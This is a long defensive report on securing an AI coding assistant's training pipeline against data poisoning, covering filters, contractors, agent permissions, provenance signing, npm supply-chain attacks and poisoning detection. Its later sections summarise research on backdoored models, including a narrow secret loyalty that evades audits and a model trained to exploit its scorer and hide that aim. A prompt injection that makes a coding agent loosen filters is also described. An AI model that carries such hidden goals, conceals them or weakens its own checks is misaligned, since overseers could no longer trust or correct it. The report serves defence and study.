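Filters need to be kept secret as well as protected against changes, because an attacker who knows the rules can write poison that passes them. Banerjee and Aarne propose dividing the filtering work among teams, with one looking for spam and another for hidden messages, so that no ordinary employee knows the whole system. Secrecy helps Brackenfold less, because its few simple checks are easy to guess.

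Replacing the filter is a more direct attack. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish swapping a good filter for a worse one from interfering with its development, for example by poisoning the data that trains it. A small loss of accuracy can help the attacker a great deal. If a backdoor needs N poisoned tokens in the training set and the filter catches a share c of what the attacker submits, the attacker has to submit:

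N / (1 − c)

In this calculation, N, the number of poisoned tokens that must get past the filter, is about 287,000, based on the 250-document experiments. An attacker then needs to submit 287 million tokens if the filter catches 99.9% of poison, but only 29 million if it catches 99%. A drop of less than one percentage point in the filter's catch rate therefore cuts the tokens needed by nine-tenths. In experiments, real filters have caught far less than 99% of poison.

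Planting samples that the filter should catch can reveal such a drop. Banerjee and Aarne call this canary testing and treat a missed sample as a possible sign of tampering. A few samples can reveal a broken filter but not a slightly weakened one. A filter whose catch rate had fallen from 99.9% to 99% would still catch all of 20 samples about 82% of the time. With 1,000 samples, the expected number of misses would rise from one to ten. An alarm triggered by five or more misses would detect the drop about 97% of the time and go off falsely in fewer than 1% of tests.

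The samples should enter through the same route as ordinary data, and the people who maintain the filter should not know which files are samples. Brackenfold keeps the list of samples with the security engineer, uses samples that would do no harm if one got through, and removes any that the filter misses before training. It also plants good files to check whether someone has changed the filter to discard safe examples.

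Planted samples test the filter only on the problems it was built to catch, so a perfect score would not mean that Brackenfold's filter stops insecure code. An attacker could also add an exception that admits files from one account, and the filter would still catch all the samples. Comparing the running filter's fingerprint with the approved version's would reveal that change.

### Labelling contractors

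Brackenfold cannot set permissions inside the labelling contractor's systems, so it relies on the contract and its own checks. The contract can require a separate login for each labeller, identity checks for remote workers, a record of who wrote each task, and notice of any break-in within 72 hours. It can also forbid the contractor from passing work to another firm without Brackenfold's consent.

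The NSA suggests requiring suppliers to formally certify that their systems contain no known compromised data. A supplier that has never checked its data can honestly sign such a certificate, because it covers only compromises the supplier knows about. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that suppliers still lack good ways to prove to developers that their data is sound.

Some AI companies keep contractors' work on their own platforms, as many of Mercor's customers did before its breach. Brackenfold uses a cheaper version of this, a separate intake area where the contractor's account can add files but cannot alter or delete anything, including its own earlier deliveries. Each delivery gets a fingerprint on arrival and stays in the area until it has passed automatic tests and a sample review. If an intruder later edits the contractor's copy, Brackenfold's copy stays the same. The ratings service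 has its own intake area, in line with the NSA's advice to apply the same security standards to user feedback as to training data.

Reviewers sample some tasks from every labeller, choosing them after delivery so that labellers cannot know which ones will be read. Suppose 40 labellers write 1,000 tasks each and one of them plants 50 flaws. Reading 50 tasks from each labeller is about as likely to include a flawed one as the simple random sample of 2,000 considered earlier. The main advantage of sampling every labeller is that reviewers read some of everyone's work. If they find a flaw, they can check that person's 950 unread tasks first, out of the 38,000 unread in total. This shortcut fails if an intruder has spread the flaws across many logins.

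The company also rechecks tasks after accepting them. A program compares each task with the fingerprint taken on the day it was delivered, which would reveal tampering by Brackenfold's own staff. Reviewers reread a small sample whenever they learn of a new way to hide a flaw.

### Agents with write access

Brackenfold uses a coding agent to maintain its crawler and filters. If the agent reads crawled files while it has permission to change a filter, a prompt injection in a public repository could make it loosen the rules, so an attacker wouldn't need a login. The simplest protection is to let an agent that reads untrusted text propose changes but not apply them.

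NIST's draft profile recommends giving AI systems their own traceable identities and only the permissions their role requires. If an agent works under an engineer's login, its actions are logged as the engineer's. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlay for Securing AI Systems* (2026) suggests a separate, unshared identity for each training pipeline, and service accounts that can reach only particular datasets, models and computing resources. That document concerns predictive systems, such as software that forecasts equipment failures, but the advice applies equally to Brackenfold.

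A second agent is a poor substitute for a human approver if it runs on the same model as the first. Suppose each agent misses 30% of malicious changes. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss only 9%, but two copies of one model may make the same mistakes and both miss nearly 30%. Agents can also submit small changes faster than people can read them, so Brackenfold limits how many each agent may propose in a day.

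The same limits apply to Brackenfold's earlier model. The model's account can add solutions to the intake area but cannot change the filters that screen them.

### What official guidance asks for

Governments have published a lot of advice on these controls, but none of the documents in this table requires a private company like Brackenfold to follow it.

| Document | What it asks for | Status |
|---|---|---|
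| Data security guidance from the NSA and its partners | Signed records of changes, supplier certificates and an integrity check before training | Published in May 2025; advisory |
| SP 800-218A, by Booth and colleagues | Least privilege, protection of training data against changes, and analysis for signs of poisoning before use | Published in July 2024; voluntary for private organisations |
| NIST's cybersecurity profile for AI | Limited permissions for people and agents, and tested backups of clean data | Preliminary draft from December 2025 |
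| NIST's control overlay for predictive AI | Unshared identities and narrow access for training pipelines | Outline from January 2026 |

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's announcement *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the joint guidance. In that guidance, the NSA recommends that organisations without the resources to vet web-crawled data avoid using it until some system for establishing trust exists. This would be hard for Brackenfold to accept because its product depends on such data. The company would have to pay for better vetting or knowingly accept the risk.

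Later research casts doubt on another of the NSA's suggestions, which is to outnumber a small set of poisoned examples with clean data so that the model "forgets" them. Souly and colleagues found that extra clean data barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed to create a backdoor.

Booth and colleagues describe their recommendations as a starting point and "not a checklist". They give high priority to protecting training data from unauthorised changes and checking it for poison before use, medium priority to tracking where data came from, and low priority to archiving the supporting files for each release. A company worried about poisoning should rank archiving higher, because investigators cannot examine data it did not keep. Booth and colleagues also explain that a customer and a developer can make such advice binding through a contract that sets out who is responsible for each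 practice and how each party will show that it has complied. A bank could require such a contract with Brackenfold, and Brackenfold could require one with its contractor.

A control overlay adapts SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, to a particular kind of system. The overlay most relevant to Brackenfold will cover AI developers and, according to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, would link the general controls to the practices in SP 800-218A. NIST planned to publish the first full drafts in the series by mid-2026 and finish in 2027 if it had the resources. As of October 2026, the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*, lists nothing newer than the January outline. Companies would not have to adopt the finished overlays in full, since NIST invites them to borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions as apply.

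*prEN 18282*, a draft standard from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), covers measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, but only in high-risk AI systems.

The best-known scale of security levels for AI comes from a 2024 report by RAND, a US research organisation, on preventing the theft of model weights. Its highest level, SL5, is meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states. Banerjee and Aarne complain that integrity has no equivalent scale. More recent work on SL5 does cover tampering. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national programme against theft, malicious modification and sabotage. The SL5 Task Force (2026) has published version 0.1 of a standard that aims to let laboratories reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. This version concentrates on work that takes years to plan, such as buildings and hardware, so it will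 not replace a company's own rules about who may edit a filter.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists decision-makers at AI laboratories among its more than 50 participants. Their involvement suggests that laboratories take the problem seriously, but it does not indicate that any of them has adopted the controls.

### Objections to tight controls

Banerjee and Aarne concede that many of these measures slow people down enough to discourage companies from adopting them. Waiting for approval can take far longer than the review itself. If Brackenfold's engineers make 30 filter changes a month and each review takes 20 minutes, the reviews take 10 hours in total. If each change waits half a day for an approver, an engineer who makes them one after another loses 15 working days.

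The company can shorten the wait for approval by naming several approvers, and it can let researchers experiment with few restrictions. They can copy a frozen dataset into a separate area, change it freely and train test models there, because nothing from that area can go directly to customers. A promising change then needs approval once instead of at every attempt. A flaw could still pass from an experiment into a release if it is in a long script that the approver only skims.

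Dividing knowledge of the filters among teams may also make the filters worse. For example, 50 nearly identical repositories from new accounts would suggest a coordinated attack, but if one team deletes near-duplicates before another looks for suspicious accounts, the second team may see only one of them. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge this problem and add that dividing knowledge concentrates power in the few people who understand the whole pipeline. Brackenfold has too few engineers for such divisions. It lets all its data engineers read the filters, keeps the planted samples secret, and relies on approvals and logs. A large laboratory that expects foreign intelligence services to recruit its staff has more reason to divide the work, but it would still need a trusted group that can see the results of every stage.

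Senior insiders are the hardest to restrain, because a second approval gives little protection if the person requesting the change can dismiss the approver. Booth and colleagues recommend that someone who took no part in a software design should review it. By the same reasoning, at least one approver should report to a different manager. Brackenfold also uses write-once storage with a retention date that no account can shorten, and sends a copy of its log to an outside auditor. The chief executive may skip an approval in an emergency, but the system then automatically notifies the board and the auditor. A chief executive could still replace the approvers, cancel the auditor's contract and order a new pipeline without these controls. That would take time and the help of several employees, any of whom might refuse or report it.

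## Provenance records and signatures, and what they prove

Permissions and approvals make it harder to tamper with Brackenfold's pipeline, but an outsider can't see whether they worked. A bank that buys the assistant might ask for evidence that it received the model Brackenfold tested, and that the model learned from the data Brackenfold approved. Brackenfold can answer with provenance, the record of where an item came from and who or what produced it, although this record is good evidence for some claims and can't support others at all.

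### Four claims about a file

Suppose the labelling contractor delivers a file of 1,000 tasks. Someone who has "verified" the file might mean any of four things.

| Claim | Supporting tool | How the claim can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| This file is unchanged | Hash | The file was already bad when someone computed the hash |
| This party produced it | Signature | A thief signed it with the party's key |
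| This process produced it | Attestation | An attacker controlled the process or its inputs |
| Its content is harmless | None | |

Brackenfold already takes a fingerprint, called a hash, of every delivery. SHA-256, a common hashing method, produces a 256-bit number from a file of any size. If Brackenfold's hash matches the one the contractor published, the file did not change in transit. The check won't detect a change if an intruder can replace both the file and the published hash.

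A contractor can sign a file's hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An intruder who alters the file can't produce a valid signature for the new version without the private key. The signature shows who controlled the key, and that person may not be the author. Anyone can download another developer's model, sign it and publish it as their own.

An attestation is a signed statement that a given system carried out a given step on given inputs. It is only as reliable as the system that signs it. For this delivery, an attestation might record that the contractor's platform exported the tasks from 40 named accounts after running its automatic tests.

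If a labeller planted a flaw before the export, the hash, signature and attestation would all be correct, and none of them would reveal it.

### Build levels and attestations

Most of these tools come from efforts to protect the software supply chain, the steps and suppliers that turn source code into a finished program. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a widely used set of guidelines for protecting it. SLSA describes access settings as "almost impossible to get right and keep right", because people make mistakes and permissions accumulate, so it calls for proof that each package came from the proper process.

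The proof is usually an in-toto attestation. In-toto is an open framework for recording the steps in a supply chain. An attestation ties a set of claims to the hash of a particular item, so nobody can reuse the claims for a different one. SLSA specifies which claims a build record needs and how well the build system must protect them.

| SLSA build level | Requirement | Protection |
|---|---|---|
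| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | A record exists of how the package was built | Catches honest mistakes, but is easy to forge |
| 2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the record | Exposes tampering after the build |
| 3 | The platform also isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key out of their reach | Prevents most tampering during the build |

Although SLSA is mainly for software, its definitions cover any fixed piece of data, so Brackenfold could treat a training run as a build. At level 2, the training service, rather than the engineer who started the run, would sign the record. At level 3, the training code could not reach the signing key, and one run could not alter files that another would use.

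A SLSA level does not measure the quality of the code or the honesty of its producer. It also covers only one build, so a package can reach level 3 while depending on others that have no provenance. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) gives an idea of how much code that leaves out. Its reference set contains 48 open-source projects that together could collect data, train a model and run it. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, which lead to 11,508 packages once indirect dependencies are included. The total is about 392 million lines of code, with nearly four lines from dependencies for every line in the chosen projects.

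Brackenfold would use only part of such a collection, but even a tiny risk per package adds up. If each of the 11,508 packages had a one in 100,000 chance of being compromised in a year, and the chances were independent, the chance of at least one compromise would be:

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^11,508 ≈ 11%

### Bills of materials and signed models

A software bill of materials lists a program's components, like the ingredient list on a food packet. SLSA compares its guidelines to the hygiene rules and tamper-proof seals that make the ingredient list credible. Both matter to Brackenfold because when another library is attacked as LiteLLM was, the list would show whether the company uses that library, and the build record would show whether the list describes the program that customers received.

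Bills of materials for AI list models and datasets as well as software components. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary minimum contents for them, in seven groups. The group on models includes a hash of the weights and the model's lineage, such as the earlier model it was fine-tuned from. Another group covers datasets, including the identity and provenance of the data, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* reports. The list's author should also sign it. The signature shows who compiled the list and that nobody has changed it since, but the author may still have left something out. For ordinary software, CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), published in July, also includes an author's signature and component hashes.

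Model signing is further along in practice. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) that lists the hash of every file in a model and signs the whole list once. Verification therefore fails if an attacker replaces the settings file with an older, genuine version, a change that separate signatures for each file would not reveal.

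OpenSSF recommends signing a model during training and checking the signature whenever someone uploads it, deploys it or uses it to build another model. Mihai Maruseac, who leads its AI working group, reported in OpenSSF's July 2026 podcast *Signing the Future* that NVIDIA was signing new models on its public hub. He also said OpenSSF had been working with Kaggle, a site for sharing models and data, to sign models on upload. Training frameworks such as PyTorch did not yet refuse models with bad signatures, though Maruseac hopes they will.

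Signing datasets was still a plan at that point. The technical obstacle is small, because the signing software treats a model as a folder of files and could do the same for a dataset. Brackenfold could already sign its frozen datasets with general-purpose tools, but other companies' software might not be able to read the result. Sharif has proposed a format for attesting training data in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, but the draft is one individual's proposal.

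### A signed record of one training run

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) lists six kinds of claim that a developer could record about a training run. The table applies them to Brackenfold.

| Claim | What Brackenfold would record |
|---|---|
| Data lineage | The hash of the frozen dataset, the version of each source and how often training repeats it |
| Code lineage | The exact versions of the training scripts and settings |
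| Dependencies and environment | Every installed package with its version, and the hash of the system image |
| Hyperparameters | A hash of the learning rate, random seed and similar settings |
| Computing context | A hash of the chip type and driver versions |
| Run metadata | Start and end times, and hashes of the training log and the finished checkpoint |

A hash lets Brackenfold keep its settings confidential and later prove which ones it used. Brackenfold must also store the settings themselves, because nobody can read them back from the hash. The secrecy is imperfect, since an outsider who knew all but one of the settings could try plausible values for the missing one until the hash matched.

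The list has no separate entry for the model that training started from. Brackenfold needs one because it builds on a downloaded model that could already contain a backdoor. Cesarano and Monperrus would also record policy decisions, such as the test score a checkpoint must reach before release. Changing that threshold can change which model customers receive, even if the data and code stay the same.

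When the run ends, the training service signs the record with a key that the engineers cannot use. Brackenfold compresses the model before release, which gives it a new hash, so the compression program signs a second record linking the compressed file to the original. The bank can then check the chain in four steps:

1. It computes the hash of the model it received and finds the compression record with that hash.
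2. It follows that record to the training record for the original model.
3. It verifies both signatures.
4. It compares the dataset's hash in the training record with the one in Brackenfold's signed approval.

Maruseac describes a proposal to store each signed statement about a model on its own line of a file, and acknowledges that somebody could delete a line. The remaining signatures would still be valid, even if the deleted line recorded a failed security test. The bank should therefore require a fixed set of statements, including the test results, and reject a model if any is missing.

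### A gate that checks the records

Records are useful only if someone acts on them. Tan and colleagues propose an automatic gate that every model, dataset or package must pass before it enters a trusted environment such as the training system. The gate checks the file format, verifies any signatures and attestations, and scans for malicious code. It can also use results from tools that run an item in isolation and monitor it for suspicious behaviour. It then allows, quarantines or blocks the item and records the reasons for its decision.

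In the worked example, a team downloads an unsigned model from a public hub, in a format that allows hidden code to run when a program loads it. The gate quarantines the model and lists what its release would require, such as a safer format or proof of origin. If the team can run the model in isolation and sees it start unexpected programs or contact outside servers, the gate blocks it.

Quarantine is a sensible response to missing evidence, because many harmless models have no signatures, but it could create a lot of work. If Brackenfold brought in 200 items a month, 80% lacked signed provenance, and each of those took 30 minutes to review, its staff would spend 80 hours a month on the queue (illustrative figures). They might start approving items without looking closely.

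*Attesting LLM Pipelines* contains an evaluation plan but no results. Tan and colleagues intend to test three scenarios: a malicious package that a program installs in place of a private one with the same name, harmful files from model hubs, and models with backdoors. They would measure coverage as the share of attack steps that trigger at least one of the gate's rules. A gate that quarantined everything would score perfectly on that measure, so the planned count of false alarms matters just as much.

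The backdoor scenario also leaves out the most difficult case, in which a model learns from poisoned data in a properly run pipeline and so has complete and accurate records. The scenario would test the gate on backdoored models with insufficient provenance. Tan and colleagues accept that static analysis cannot fully detect subtle backdoors and that provenance helps only where suppliers provide it.

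### Miasma and valid provenance on malicious packages

On 1 June 2026, the security company Wiz found malicious code in packages that the business software company Red Hat publishes on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. The code stole passwords and access keys. The malicious packages had valid attestations, which makes the attack, known as Miasma, a useful test of provenance, although it is not a known case of data poisoning.

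CybelAngel's *Miasma Supply Chain Attack* attributes the attack to stolen publishing credentials that had been in logs of stolen passwords for nearly seven weeks. Wiz's *Miasma* (2026), a first-hand analysis, gives a more precise account. The attacker had taken over a Red Hat employee's GitHub account and used it to add files to Red Hat's repositories without code review. These files made GitHub's build service request a temporary npm credential and run a program that published the malicious packages. The attacker did not need a permanent npm key, and the attestations were valid because they came from the real build service.

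Microsoft's *Preinstall persistence inside Red Hat npm Miasma credential-stealing campaign* (2026) also found authentic provenance signatures, and counted 32 affected packages with more than 90 malicious versions. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) confirms the compromised account and the unauthorised changes but does not mention provenance. Red Hat said customers did not need to act.

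Short-lived credentials gave little protection here because the attacker could make the build service request new ones. Most of the first malicious versions were gone by 13:00 UTC, but the attacker began a second wave at 13:44.

Three weeks earlier, attackers had published malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, an open-source JavaScript project. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) explains that they planted a file in a cache shared by several builds. The official release build loaded the file, which then took the publishing credential from the machine's memory. The malicious packages' attestations correctly identified TanStack's repository, release process and main branch. Provenance built into npm reaches only SLSA level 2, although several reports described these attestations as level 3, which requires isolation that the build platform lacked.

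Different checks would have helped against the two attacks. The "probably" entries in this table are inferences from the published accounts.

| Check | Would it have exposed or stopped the TanStack attack? | Would it have exposed or stopped Miasma? |
|---|---|---|
| The signature is valid | No | No |
| The package came from the expected repository | No | No |
| The package came from the main branch | No | Probably |
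| Signed evidence shows that someone reviewed the code | Probably not | Probably |
| The platform isolates builds, as level 3 requires | Yes | Probably not |

The Miasma attacker ran the builds from new branches with names such as "oidc-61fff775", so a rule that accepted only the main branch would probably have excluded them. The builds would also have lacked evidence of code review, which SLSA's newer Source Track covers. Isolation would have helped less because the attacker wrote the build instructions. According to SLSA, the two TanStack builds that published malicious packages had officially failed. An alert for packages published by failed builds could have exposed the attack within minutes.

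An intruder with a training engineer's account at Brackenfold could start a run on an unapproved dataset, and the training service would sign an accurate record of that run. A customer who checked only the signature would accept the model. To catch the substitution, the customer would also have to compare the dataset hash in the record with the hash of the approved dataset. If the intruder had instead poisoned the approved dataset before its hash was recorded, the model would pass both checks.

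### Problems specific to machine learning

Software provenance works best when the inputs stay fixed and the same process always gives the same output. Machine learning often breaks both conditions.

Web pages change for legitimate reasons, so a hash check like the one Carlini and colleagues proposed would mostly flag harmless changes. Suppose 2% of Brackenfold's 2 million crawled files change in an ordinary month, and an attacker alters another 250. Comparing hashes would flag 40,250 files, of which about 0.6% would be malicious. Cesarano and Monperrus recommend recording the state of each source when it is collected. For Brackenfold, that means keeping its own copy of each file with the address, time and hash. The copy preserves what the model learned from, but it can't show whether the file was safe.

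Because weights change at every training step, Brackenfold can hash only saved checkpoints. It can hash each checkpoint as soon as the training program saves it, and check the hash before resuming from it. This would catch a form of sabotage that Maruseac mentions, in which an intern altered a checkpoint and a colleague's training run restarted from the damaged copy. The check would miss an intruder who changed the weights in memory between two saves, because Brackenfold would compute the next checkpoint's hash from the altered weights.

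Repeating a training run rarely gives exactly the same weights, partly because computers round numbers, so the order of additions matters. In a common number format, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, because the format cannot hold 10¹⁶ + 1 exactly, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. The processors in a training system may add numbers in a different order each time, and the tiny differences grow over millions of steps. Cesarano and Monperrus call training inherently non-reproducible. That is a fair description of large runs but a little too strong for small ones, since engineers can sometimes force a fixed order on identical machines, although this slows training.

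With ordinary software, an independent party can often rebuild a program from its source and compare the hashes. But with model training, a mismatch doesn't prove tampering, because runs differ even when nobody has tampered with them. Someone who controls the training system can therefore produce a poisoned model with valid provenance, and nobody can expose it by repeating the run in this way.

Cesarano and Monperrus suggest confining the problem to the training step. Brackenfold's filtering, merging and compression programs can be made to give identical output each time, so a second machine could rerun them and compare the hashes. That would reveal whether an intruder had changed the filter program on the main machine. For the training step, Cesarano and Monperrus suggest checking whether a repeated run gives a statistically similar model, or using processors that sign a record of the code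 they ran. A statistical comparison could easily miss a backdoor if the test prompts did not include the trigger. Neither method yet works at the scale of the largest training runs.

Text written by a model can pass on that model's faults to a new model trained on it. Brackenfold can attest that its earlier model wrote a particular set of 100,000 solutions, and the attestation will be correct even if that model has a backdoor. The new model's provenance therefore includes the base model, the earlier model and the data from every other source. The record for each batch of generated text should include the hash of the model that wrote it, the prompts, and any outside material the model read.

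According to Cesarano and Monperrus, SLSA and in-toto can't represent this kind of ancestry because they assume a single parent. But SLSA's own definitions are broader and describe a build as turning a set of inputs into a set of outputs. Incomplete records are probably the bigger obstacle. SLSA requires only a best effort at listing a build's dependencies, and Cesarano and Monperrus note that model developers have commercial and legal reasons to keep their data and methods private.

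### Why lineage is worth keeping

Lineage is the record that links each piece of data to the datasets, training runs and models that used it. Lineage doesn't prevent poisoning, but when someone finds poisoned data, a developer without this record may not know which models used it.

Missing lineage records made it harder to withdraw models trained on LAION-5B, a set of five billion captioned images. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory identified more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse in the dataset and recommended withdrawing models trained on it where feasible. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that this was impossible to automate, because no software connected the dataset to all the models derived from it.

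Signed lineage records let responders search for the affected models. Maruseac describes how GUAC, an OpenSSF tool that combines provenance records, could mark a dataset as unsuitable and list every model that needs retraining. The search has to follow models as well as data. If one of Brackenfold's models learned from a poisoned delivery and then wrote solutions used to train its successor, the successor belongs on the list even if it never used the delivery. Models with no such connection can stay in service, provided the records are complete.

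Investigators can't recover missing lineage by training the model again. Cesarano and Monperrus note that the original record is the only authoritative account of how a model was made. Brackenfold should therefore start recording provenance before it suspects a problem. If each record takes an illustrative 500 bytes, the records for one dataset version of 2.44 million items would need about 1.2 gigabytes, so storage is not a serious obstacle.

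Getting the information from suppliers is harder. Brackenfold can require it in its contract with the labelling firm, but has no such leverage over the developer of a free base model. If that developer publishes nothing about its training data, Brackenfold can record only which file it downloaded, when and from where, and whether anyone had signed it.

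## Signs of poisoning and how reliable they are

Brackenfold's model can learn from poisoned data even if all the company's records are accurate, so the company also has to look for signs of poisoning. Early signs usually reveal little about the model, and the most direct ones may not appear until customers are using it.

| Where the sign appears | What it can show | When it arrives | Main weakness |
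|---|---|---|---|
| Access logs and supplier notices | Someone had the opportunity to change data | Minutes to months after an intrusion | Opportunity is not proof of a change |
| The data | Suspicious examples and who supplied them | Before training | Well-made poison looks normal |
| The course of training | Odd behaviour in an early checkpoint | During the run | Little evidence beyond simple backdoors |
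| The finished model | Unwanted behaviour, sometimes with its trigger | Before release | Tests may never come near the trigger |
| User reports | Harm in real use | After release | Many innocent causes |

### Access logs and supplier notices

Suppose a labeller who usually submits eight tasks a day submits 60 in ten minutes, from a country where the contractor employs nobody. The log is good evidence that someone else used the account. It doesn't show that the 60 tasks contain flaws, but reviewers now have 60 tasks to read instead of 40,000.

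Logs are much less useful for detecting people who don't need to break in. A stranger who publishes bad code never logs in to Brackenfold's systems, and a dishonest labeller works from the usual place at the usual hours. A clean log is therefore evidence against a break-in, but hardly any evidence against these two threats, which are at the top of the company's threat table.

Supplier notices can arrive very late. Mercor's letter to affected experts came three months after the intruder first got in, although the company had confirmed the breach publicly much sooner. A company that trains a model every month could release three models in that time. Brackenfold's contract requires notice within 72 hours, but the contractor can't report a break-in it hasn't discovered. The most useful details in a notice are the dates, the accounts involved and whether the intruder could write to the data as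 well as read it.

### Signs in the data

An anomaly score measures how far an example lies from the rest of the dataset. Perplexity, a common score, works well on gibberish and on odd words inserted into normal sentences, because both are hard to predict. It works badly on code that looks sound but leaves out a certificate check, because every line is ordinary.

Other scores use a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading an example. Clustering methods look for a small group of examples whose activations differ from the others. Spectral methods find the direction v in which the activations vary most, and score each example by how far it lies along that direction:

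sᵢ = ((hᵢ − μ) · v)²

Here hᵢ is the activation for example i and μ is the average over all examples. The method works if the poisoned examples share something unusual that accounts for much of the variation, which may not be true of a few dozen poisoned tasks in a varied dataset. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* that these methods also require the poisoned training set, so Brackenfold can apply them to its own data but not to the data used to train the base model it downloaded.

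Poisoning is especially hard to spot in user ratings because a single dishonest rating looks just like an honest one. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which poisoning 0.5% of preference data could produce harmful behaviour and simple anomaly detection failed to prevent it. For Brackenfold, 0.5% would be 1,500 ratings.

Duplicate checks look for coordination between examples instead of oddity in any one of them. Identical files have identical hashes. For near-duplicates, a program can split each file into short overlapping sequences of tokens and compare the two sets:

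J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A similarity of 1 means the files contain the same sequences, and 0 means they share none. Programmers often copy each other's code, so high similarity is weak evidence, but checking where the files came from can strengthen it. Suppose 40 files are nearly identical and 30 of them come from accounts opened in the same week. If only 0.5% of crawled files normally come from accounts that new, the expected number among 40 is 0.2. The group could still be a class of students doing the same homework, which a person could probably establish in a few minutes. Brackenfold has to run this check before its filter deletes duplicates.

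A language model can review far more training data than a person can. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested this kind of review on data that gives a model a narrow secret loyalty. The poisoned model encouraged users to take extreme, harmful action on behalf of one politician, but only if the user already held extreme views that would help that politician. Otherwise it behaved normally. They mixed the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones in three proportions, drew 100 conversations from each mixture, and asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate each conversation from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was.

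| Poison share | Poisoned conversations expected in a sample of 100 | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | About 12 | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | About 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | About 3 | 3 | 1 |

The counts are very small, but they suggest that the monitor gave its top rating to roughly 40% of the poisoned conversations and 2% of the harmless ones. Most attacks would poison a much smaller share of the data. If 50 of the contractor's 40,000 tasks were poisoned and the same rates applied, the monitor would flag about 820 tasks, of which 20 would be poisoned. Reviewers who read 2,000 tasks at random would expect to find two or three poisoned ones. The monitor can therefore save a lot of work even if about 97% of its flags are wrong, provided that people read the tasks it flags.

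Brackenfold should expect a lower detection rate, since encouragement of political violence is easier to recognise than a subtle security flaw. The safety models in Boisvert and colleagues' tests caught at most 8% of directly planted records. Some published poisons go unnoticed even by a reviewer who knows what to look for. Lamerton and Roger warn that data-level monitoring may not last as a defence.

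### Signs during training

Training error is a poor indicator of a backdoor. If 100 of 40,000 examples are poisoned, they make up only 0.25% of the average, and ordinary variation between training steps would hide their effect. The model's behaviour at intermediate checkpoints may be more revealing.

For comparison with the secret loyalty, Lamerton and Roger trained a simple backdoor in which a fixed phrase made the model declare its love for the politician. The backdoor became fully effective within 900 training examples. At about 1,000 examples, the model also made the declaration on 21% of inputs without the trigger. By 16,000 examples this rate had fallen to 1%, presumably because the model had learned when not to make the declaration.

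A tester who tried 50 ordinary prompts at the peak would almost certainly have seen the declaration at least once. At the 1% rate, the chance would have been about 40%. Brackenfold could run a fixed set of prompts through several of the checkpoints it already saves and compare the answers. This takes little effort, but the evidence comes from one backdoor with an unmistakable output. A brief rise in insecure code could look like the ordinary mistakes of a half-trained model.

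### Questioning the finished model

An auditor who has only a finished model can talk to it and see what it does. Lamerton and Roger tried this on models trained with all three mixtures. Among other techniques, they asked the models directly about hidden loyalties, gave them the start of a confession to continue, and had them write both sides of a conversation. They collected 30 answers for each technique at each level of background knowledge.

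None of the answers revealed the loyalty when the auditor did not know the politician's name, even if the auditor knew what kind of user would activate it. When the auditor knew the name, the best technique revealed the loyalty 3% of the time on the models with 12.5% and 6.25% poisoned data, and never on the one with 3.125%. All three models still showed the loyalty in 55% to 65% of test conversations that met its conditions. Zero out of 30 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%, so the result does not show that questioning never works. It does show a large advantage for reading the data, because the circumstances that activate the behaviour are written out there, while an auditor asking questions has to guess them.

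Anthropic's 2025 auditing game supports the same conclusion. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal that aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the hidden objective, while the team that could only query the model did not. Because only one team had such limited access, its failure could be due to skill or luck as much as to access.

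AI agents can replay the game many times, which helps separate these explanations. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools (tools for reading a model's internal workings) solved the game in 13% of attempts. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42%. The interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to solving the game. Anthropic used the same game to develop and test the agent, so the success rates may not carry over to other models.

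But access to the weights is not always decisive. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent 56 models with planted behaviours and compared the tools it could use. The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 58% with the best tool, which had a helper model write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text. That tool worked without reading the target's internals and beat every tool that read them. The agent often failed to make good use of internal evidence, even when it pointed towards the answer.

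Most of that improvement came from models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The hardest models had learned from demonstrations and were then trained further not to confess. No tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on those models. A labeller's poisoned solutions are demonstrations, so Brackenfold should not rely on the 58% figure.

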